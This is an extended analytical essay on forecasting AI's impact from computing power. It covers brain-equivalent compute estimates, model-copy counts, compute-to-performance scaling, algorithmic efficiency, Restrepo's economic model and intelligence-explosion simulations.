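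Altman's date, the end of 2028, is three years after the 20 million H100e estimate. Three triplings would bring the stock to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or about 6.5 × 10^13 per person. If "intellectual capacity" means FLOP/s, his forecast holds only if the brain figure is about 6 × 10^13 or lower. That limit is inside the mechanistic range but about fifteen times below the central figure. If yearly additions grow only 2.5-fold, the stock reaches about 345 million H100e and the limit falls to about 4 × 10^13. If the stock triples three times but only the tenth that does advanced work for users counts, the limit is about 6 × 10^12, which is below the whole mechanistic range.

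### Counting copies of a model

Another approach is to calculate how many copies of a particular AI model the chips can run, and how fast, which doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Dean did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, using a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes a second.

His model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes of a chip's memory. The weights and a reserve of 1.8 terabytes leave 11 terabytes for the conversations' intermediate results, enough for 440 conversations at once. To write the next token for all of them, the chip reads the weights and the intermediate results, 16 terabytes in total, so each conversation gets 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies of the model at that speed. If operators instead spread the model over groups of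 ten chips, with ten conversations per group, the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies, but each would write 1,350 tokens a second.

The faster setting produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. The number of copies therefore depends on how fast the operator wants each one to think, and a population figure is of little use without a speed.

Dean projected that the leading company would run 300,000 copies of its model in early 2027, at about 20 times human thinking speed. By the end of that year he expected about a million copies at 50 times human speed, although his detailed table has 600,000 at a somewhat lower speed. Both versions use 6 per cent of the company's compute, about a million H100e. That hardware matches a million brains under the 10^15 conversion, but a million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. Part of the gap comes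 from his assumption that the model shrinks fivefold during 2027 without losing ability. The forecast also depends on AI taking over much of AI research, which he called uncertain. His estimate of total compute has held up better, since he expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the model GPT-5. It calculated from OpenAI's hardware and message traffic that the company generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so dividing the two gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. In software tests by METR, an evaluation group, it used 100,000 to a million tokens on jobs that take a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million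 workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90 per cent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same hardware's computing capacity by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

The comparison also depends on how many tokens a day are assumed to equal one person's thinking. Altman's figure of 20,000 is a twelfth of the 240,000 that Epoch AI assumed. If machine output triples every year, using the larger figure would delay the date when machines produce as many tokens as people by more than two years.

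The newest estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It estimates how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could supply, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run, where an agent is one continuous session of a model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and supply the working hours of 8 billion people. These are upper limits for the end of 2027, because data centres take time to build.

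### What parity would mean

Machines running the cheaper model could work more hours than the world's workforce within a couple of years. Yet customers still pay far more to run fewer, better agents, because ability matters more than hours on many tasks. Li and Bye also doubt that demand will keep up. If a fifth of the compute served paying customers at October 2026 prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if their revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

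A computer that performs as many operations per second as a brain doesn't necessarily have the same abilities either. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, equivalent to 400 brains at the central estimate, but nobody had software that could make it do even one person's job. Conversely, a model can do some tasks that no person could.

Most human thought isn't paid work. If 3.6 billion people work 40 hours a week, paid work takes up about a tenth of the total time that the world's 8.3 billion brains run, at 168 hours a week each. Machines could therefore match the brain time spent on paid work about two years before they match all human brain time. The rest goes to sleep, conversation, raising children and everything else people do, and matching it in FLOP/s would not by itself change those activities.

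Even a rough estimate of the brain's computing power can show when hardware stops being the obstacle. Moravec defended his forecasts by saying that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", and on that view a date that is wrong by five years is still useful. On AI Impacts' median estimate, perfect software would have added at most 1,500 minds to the world in 2016, so no discovery in programming could have had much effect through the number of minds alone.

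Today's hardware is already enough to match the brains of at least a small, valuable workforce. The leading AI laboratories employ around 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's estimate. Matching that many brains takes 10,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Even at 10^17 it takes a million, and OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025. At 10^17, hardware could stop holding back research about ten years before machines match the computing capacity of all human brains.

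Running a mind takes less compute than producing one, however. Carlsmith points to ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about a billion times as much compute to train as it uses on one picture. A rough comparison with people suggests that training hardware isn't scarce either. Someone aged 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s that person's brain has used about 10^24 FLOP, or 10^26 at the higher estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP. Developers can already use more compute to train one model than a brain uses in three decades, even on the higher estimate, so any remaining gap in ability has to come from how they use that compute.

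## How much ability extra computation buys

More chips change society only if they lead to more capable machines, so a forecaster needs to know how much a given increase in compute improves ability. The best evidence that ability rises at a predictable rate with compute comes from fields that had been using faster and faster computers for decades before language models existed.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

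In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and compute in five fields. The chess records run from a 1957 program to the 2019 world computer championship. The weather records come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose computers became nearly a trillion times faster between 1956 and 2017. For each field, the researchers fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of compute, whose slope gives the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in compute.

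| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 22 | 0.33°F smaller | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that find oil | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

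Forecasts four to seven days ahead gave similar slopes, and compute explained 73 to 92 per cent of the variation. In most of these fields, compute accounts for at least half of the improvement.

A chess program that gains 242 Elo points would score about 80 per cent in games against its earlier version. The engineers behind IBM's Deep Blue used a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, to plan the hardware they needed to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and their machine beat him in 1997. This is one of the best examples of a successful compute forecast, because chess has a single scale of ability and Kasparov's rating gave the engineers a fixed target on it.

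Compute helps in these fields because it lets game programs look further ahead and weather models work in finer detail. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times the computation.

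Because a regression can't prove causation, the researchers rely on experiments within each field. For example, NOAA's forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see what a machine twice as fast would produce in one hour. The owners of these systems also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, which they would have been unlikely to do if it made no difference.

The percentages probably still overstate compute's contribution. The regressions don't measure algorithms separately, though algorithms improved over the same years, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the changes in method that faster machines required. They also mention a test indicating that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more compute.

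The evidence that more compute improves results is strongest in chess and weather forecasting. Protein folding and oil exploration add little. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate compute. The oil result rests on BP alone, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or too erratic, and the researchers calculated it after removing a downward trend caused by the exhaustion of easy sites. BP's gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute also can't continue for long, because the share of wells that succeed can't exceed 100 per cent.

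### Equal gains need equal multiplications

In a production function based on the same data, performance in these fields is proportional to compute raised to a power between 0.02 and 0.11, so doubling compute improves performance by 1.4 to 8 per cent. The corresponding power for ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, in producing national output is 0.25 to 0.4. Each extra unit of compute adds very little, and compute mattered so much only because the amount in use grew by 38 to 145 per cent a year.

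NOAA's average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If error keeps falling with compute at the estimated rate, halving it again would take about 35,000 times as much compute. At 50% growth in compute a year, that would take about 25 years. Buyers got much of the past growth in compute without paying more because chips kept getting cheaper. If chips stop getting cheaper, spending will have to grow as fast as compute.

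Language models show the same pattern. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. One measure of performance, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the relation between the score and the logarithm of training compute has been close to a straight line over many factors of ten. The slope used in the paper implies about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

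Suppose a model that scores 130 took 10^25 FLOP to train. With the same methods, each additional 20 points would take about 22 times as much computation, so a score of 150 would take 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a score of 170 would take 4.7 × 10^27. On 100,000 H100s at full speed, the three training runs would last about a day, 25 days and 18 months.

If training compute tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips has been doing, the score would rise by about 7 points a year. Exponential growth in chips therefore produces steady growth in the score, so the curve of total compute is a poor guide to how fast ability grows. Steady growth can still have sudden effects, because a few extra points may make a model reliable enough to use, just as a few hundred Elo points separated a strong chess computer from one that could beat the champion.

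### Algorithmic efficiency

Training compute only partly explains a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. If reaching that level took 10^26 FLOP last year and takes a third of that now, efficiency has tripled.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, has produced several of the main estimates. The latest, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025, with co-authors), estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list others, which differ partly because some cover only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The last column shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a job to need a hundredth of the compute it needs today.

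| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to a hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 4.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All of training | 3.5× | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability on many tests | 6× | 2.6 |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10× | 2.0 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a company with a hundredth of the leader's compute could train a model as good as the leader's current one within about four years, provided it learned the newer methods. A forecast that assumes ability per FLOP stays constant will therefore be badly wrong within a year or two.

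Most of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2023 came from spending more on compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, estimate that better algorithms over that period had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, or about threefold a year. Better chips added another factor of 45.

That balance seems to have shifted. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the first author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in ability in recent years. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took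 far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figures include both pretraining and later phases of training, according to a clarification relayed in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, the company's largest ones may have taken more.

Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. At full speed, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a day. At a third of that speed, they would need three days, so training a finished model can account for only a small part of the company's chip use. Its total compute is therefore a poor guide to how much it used to train any one model.

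A rough calculation with the index gives a similar impression. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a sixfold improvement in algorithms adds nearly 12 points a year and a tripling of training compute adds 7. The total of 19 is somewhat more than the roughly 15 points a year by which the best score rose between May 2024 and November 2025. One possible reason is that compute per training run grew more slowly than the total stock of chips, which would fit Kaplan's disclosure, but the numbers are too uncertain to confirm this.

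### What the record of pretraining loss shows

The most detailed public record of recent progress tracks how well models predict text. Raschka (2026) explains the measure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.25, the loss is its negative natural logarithm, 1.39. A better prediction gives a lower loss. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over every token in a text that the model hasn't seen.

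In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. Under standard scaling laws, the fall in loss should have slowed.

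It is unclear how much of this came from compute, because the chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same models' loss plotted against the FLOP used to train them. In a forum post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem, applied all the research accumulated in that time at once and quickly trained larger models. If that is right, compute and better methods both contributed, and the rate of improvement since February may not last.

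The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely, but notes that the test text was small and that during the period OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.2 scored 152, a gain that would have taken more than 50 times the compute at the slope above. In 2026, loss has fallen faster, but the index shows no matching jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain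 from writing longer answers.

### Finding better methods also takes compute

Those who believe that compute drives progress can reasonably reply to Kaplan's figures that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models that it released, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't end up in a product. Estimates for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, are similar. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

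Researchers also can't always test their ideas on small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by only 10% in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. A developer without much compute might reject the method or never learn how well it works at large scale. One study found that pretraining efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier.

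The accounting also counts some research as growth in compute. As chips get faster and developers connect more of them, it takes constant research to keep the chips from sitting idle while they wait for one another. If that research succeeds, the chips run at the same fraction of their peak speed as before. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how an outside observer would then see a bigger training run but no gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though the bigger run depended on that research.

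For these reasons, any split between "compute" and "algorithms" depends partly on how contributions are counted. It still matters how easily researchers can replace chips. If ten times as many researchers could make up for having only a tenth of the chips, compute would be a weak constraint on new methods. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, or, much more cheaply, ask research managers what they would achieve with twice as much of each. Models now do some of the research too, which may change the answer.

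Because companies use compute for experiments as well as training, a company's total compute predicts its future models better than the size of its last training run does. Experiments do less to strengthen the link between the world's total compute and the ability of the world's AI, because once a better method becomes known, others can use it without repeating the failed experiments. A company that follows the leader therefore needs far fewer chips than the leader did.

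### Training data

Using more compute effectively also requires more training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that developers with more training compute should increase the model's size and the amount of training text in the same proportion. Since training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of text, a hundred times as much compute calls for ten times as much text. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that rate the text would have to at least double every year.

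The quality of the training text also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published recipes for building models with public collections of text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They trained many of these combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP of training compute, six years of better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The combined gain was 44-fold, or nearly twofold a year, and an outsider would probably have attributed much of it to better algorithms.

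These models were tiny, trained with about a ten-millionth of the compute used for Anthropic's models, if those took close to 10^26 FLOP. Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less at the frontier, because large models can absorb almost anything, while small ones have little room for useless text. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests using a small, fixed amount of compute can't show.

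Large models need a great deal of training text, though, and the internet isn't growing as fast as compute. Developers make the shortage worse by training smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. Repeating the same text dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger, lower-quality collection. However, Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, so data need not run short.

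By 2026, one of the two ways developers could add to the supply of training text was synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models. Patel and Han report that the leading laboratories use it widely, but they did not test how far it can extend a collection of text before the models trained on it get worse. They think the main source of progress in pretraining will stall if synthetic data can't extend the supply far, though they see no particular reason to expect that.

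Extra compute can also go into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. When a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics and programming, every attempt produces new training data, so more compute yields more data. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Achieving the same gain through pretraining alone would have taken about 30 times the compute.

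In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This would make sense if both companies had adopted the same technique at different times.

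It is hard to predict how far compute can replace data in this way. Developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the companies can say how much a tenfold increase in it would improve a model. Reinforcement learning also works best where answers can be checked quickly and easily. A program can be tested immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a medical treatment was a good one. More chips can produce more attempts at such a problem, but not the results that would show which attempt was right.

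## Models in which output grows in step with compute

More capable machines raise output only if they take over work that the economy needs. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models the case most favourable to compute, in which machines can do every kind of work. Output then grows in the long run at the same rate as compute. The model is useful even to people who doubt this will happen, because its assumptions are the conditions under which total compute would predict economic growth.

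### Work that people or computers can do

Restrepo divides the economy into types of work and lets people and computers both contribute to each:

work done = hours of human labour + compute used ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute that does as much work as one hour of human labour. If α is 10 for bookkeeping, 50 units of compute do the equivalent of five hours of human bookkeeping. Work that no machine can do has an infinite α. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which α has become finite for every type of work. Machines could then do all work if given enough compute, though employing people might still be cheaper.

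The definition covers physical work, where he assumes that computers control the machinery and counts energy together with compute. It also covers work such as therapy, where people value human contact. He assumes that enough extra compute can make up for the missing human, so α is high but finite.

Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and he suggests it may include arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support.

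If AGI arrives and compute keeps growing, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and an extra hour of it would become valuable enough to justify assigning chips to it. Some supplementary work may never become valuable enough to justify the compute, so only people would do it.

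### Adding people and compute together

The simplest case is an economy in which all work is a bottleneck and machines already do some of each type. An hour of labour at a task then has the same effect as α units of compute, so one can convert all labour into compute and add it to the existing compute, Q. The economy divides this total among its tasks. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the amount of every type of work doubles output. Doubling the total therefore doubles output, which equals the total multiplied by a constant, A.

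People add most to the total by doing whichever work within their skills would take the most compute to replace. Restrepo calls that amount of compute the compute-equivalent units (CEU) of their skill. If H is the number of people with each skill, output is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU·H)

where Σ means adding up over all skills.

Suppose that each unit of output takes one hour of design and one hour of repair. Replacing an hour of design takes 1 unit of compute, and replacing an hour of repair takes 3. A unit of output made entirely by machines therefore takes 4 units of compute, so A is a quarter. People can work 100 hours in total, on either task. Once there is enough compute, they should spend all their hours on repair, and their labour is then equivalent to 300 units of compute.

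| Compute (Q) | Output | Human share of the total | Pay per hour, in units of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 325 | 23% | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 825 | 9% | 0.75 |
| 9,000 | 2,325 | 3% | 0.75 |

The first tripling of compute in the table multiplies output by 2.5 and the second by 2.8. As the human contribution becomes negligible, each further tripling of compute comes closer to tripling output. Pay rises above its old level and then stops rising, because nobody will pay more for an hour of repair than the cost of the 3 units of compute that would replace it.

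Restrepo proves that total wages in such an economy never fall below their level before AI, as long as labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If wages did fall below that level, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing as before.

If computers also do scientific research, output grows faster than compute, because discoveries make every chip more productive. Output's growth rate is then compute's growth rate multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Output growth still explodes only if compute growth does. With a β of 2, compute growing at 20 per cent a year would give output growth of 30 per cent.

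### The brain comparison as a share of income

The human share in the table is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human labour, divided by the sum of that amount and the compute that exists. In Restrepo's model, this comparison of brains with chips sets an upper limit on labour's share of national income.

If each person's brain is counted as 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's 8.3 billion people have 415 times the computing capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and the limit on labour's share is 99.8 per cent. The limit would fall to 50 per cent when the chips matched all human brains, and to 10 per cent if their capacity then tripled twice.

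These figures are valid only if machines can do all bottleneck work. As long as some of it has an infinite α, no amount of compute can replace the people who do it, and the share is meaningless. Each person must also be counted as the compute that software needs to replace their work, which may differ greatly from the FLOP/s of a brain. Counting every brain equally would also imply that everyone earns about the same.

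Even with AGI in sight, compute may not determine how fast automation proceeds. Restrepo contrasts two transitions. In one, machines could do a job but chips are too scarce to use on it. Automation and wages then change gradually as compute grows, so a forecast of compute is informative. In the other, chips are plentiful, but each job can't be automated until there is a better algorithm for it. Firms automate a job as soon as a method works, and wages can drop suddenly, which a forecast of compute would not predict.

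### Objections to the model

The formula counts only labour and compute as inputs. In their commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson and colleagues object that production also needs things people can't make by working more, such as rare earth minerals. If the supply of one of these limits output, extra compute adds less and less. Output would then grow in step with compute only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which is plausible, but his proof doesn't cover it.

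Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace every kind of human work. People watch athletes partly because they are human, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, entertainment and education, so doubling all production need not double its value to them. But the commentators point out that it is enough for growth if machines can do a set of tasks whose expansion alone would let output grow without limit. Output could then keep pace with compute even if only humans played football.

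Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, which may be the weakest part of the model for forecasting. Microprocessors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, became 52 per cent faster each year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 per cent faster each year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. The stock of AI chips still tripled in 2025, which shows how much spending can make up for slower progress in chips, at least for a while.

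Cost can delay automation long after it becomes possible. For many tasks, AI would cost orders of magnitude more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for work computer vision could already do, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of answers from language models has fallen much faster than that, so the estimate may not apply to office work.

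Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption about α. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find reasoning easier than movement and perception, which people manage without effort. Bara supposes that some essential physical work keeps an infinite α for ever. In his version, the growth rate of output is

(1 − β) × growth of compute + β × growth of labour and its productivity

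Here β is the weight of physical work in output, not Restrepo's measure of how hard ideas are to find. Labour's share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero. If β is one half and labour doesn't change, tripling compute raises output by 73 per cent.

The conclusion depends on α being infinite. If physical work takes a large but finite amount of compute, machines eventually take it over, after 92 years in Bara's numerical example. That figure is unreliable because he uses 10^22 operations as the world's compute for a whole year, although the estimate he cites is per second. Correcting this shortens the wait to about six years. But the example has only half a million workers. With the correction and the world's 3.6 billion workers, the wait would be about 50 years at his growth rate of 22 per cent a year, or nine years if compute tripled annually.

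### Simulating the path

Restrepo's model describes an economy's long-run state. Two other models simulate how an economy might get there. In both, the share of work that AI can do depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Tom Davidson built the earlier model, which Open Philanthropy released in 2023. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second kind takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

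With effective compute growing about threefold a year, crossing that gap would take eight years. Modeling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to 12 years, and letting AI speed up research and economic growth along the way cut it to five. Running the model many times with different assumptions gave a median of about three years, with 10% of runs below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5. Readers can change the assumptions in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

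Davidson used "readily" to mean that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. His dates therefore show when AI could do the work. He left out delays in deploying it, as well as training data.

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and the economy invests part of that output in more compute. Its central assumption is a curve that relates the effective compute used in the largest training run to the share of tasks AI can do. Below a threshold, AI does only the small share it does today. Above it, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them.

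Suppose AI does 10 per cent of tasks today, and full automation takes 10,000 times the effective compute at which that share starts to rise. Each tenfold increase in effective compute past that threshold then adds 22.5 percentage points to the share. If physical compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and AI goes from the threshold to full automation in 4.2 years. Using more compute to run a model can replace some of the compute used to train it. In one example, running a model with 100 times as much compute is equivalent to making its training run ten times larger.

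*GATE* models the growth of compute, which Restrepo takes as given. The faster the economy adds chips, the more each one costs, and 30 per cent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Heat limits compute to 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, a figure Epoch AI derived from the best possible efficiency of today's type of chip and 1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. That is about 300 million times what the chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform in a year. If compute tripled every year, it would approach the limit in about 18 years. Restrepo cites an estimate that total compute could eventually reach 10^54 FLOP/s, which is more than 10^23 times higher than *GATE* allows.

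*GATE* assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximize long-run consumption and, in the basic version, knows how AI will develop. Real companies and governments are unlikely to invest so well. The model also leaves out training data, new kinds of tasks and technical progress unrelated to AI, and nobody has measured the curve that links compute to the automation of tasks. The simulations can therefore show what follows if compute drives automation, but they are not evidence that it does.

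### When AI improves AI on the same chips

A count of chips could badly understate AI's effect if AI becomes good at AI research. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 automated researchers, and these researchers find a method that halves the compute each one needs. The company can now run 20,000 on the same chips. The larger group may find the next improvement sooner, and the process may repeat. In Restrepo's terms, α falls while Q stays the same.

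The process may also fade, because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would sustain itself, without more chips or human researchers, if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. After Anthropic's models had gained 16 points, its engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out at 9 per cent a point, and the economists think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

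But the effect is growing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Any acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If training a model has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and further savings have to come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is most likely where a computer can check the results, as in programming and mathematics. AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work in the economy.

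*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the feedback needs. AI has to learn to do more research tasks and to do them with less compute. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people slow the research, much as slow tasks hold back the whole economy in the economists Jones and Tonetti's work. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more of them.

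Each kind of progress has to at least double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times, which is barely enough, and that the measure for new tasks doubles 3.45 times. The second estimate comes from METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI can complete, which have doubled in length every 131 days since 2023. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a probability. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which efficiency improves.

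### Whether experiments need more compute

Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers. It leaves out the chips used for experiments, and if the number of those chips doesn't grow enough, a million automated researchers may achieve little more than a thousand would.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research staff can replace research compute, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and the feedback can continue as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the supply of compute eventually caps research. Progress would then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion, a condition they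 find implausible.

Whitfill and Wu compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute became 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies used 2.58 per cent more of it per employee, so σ is 2.58 and compute is a good substitute for labour.

But models have grown so fast that a full-scale experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-full-scale experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

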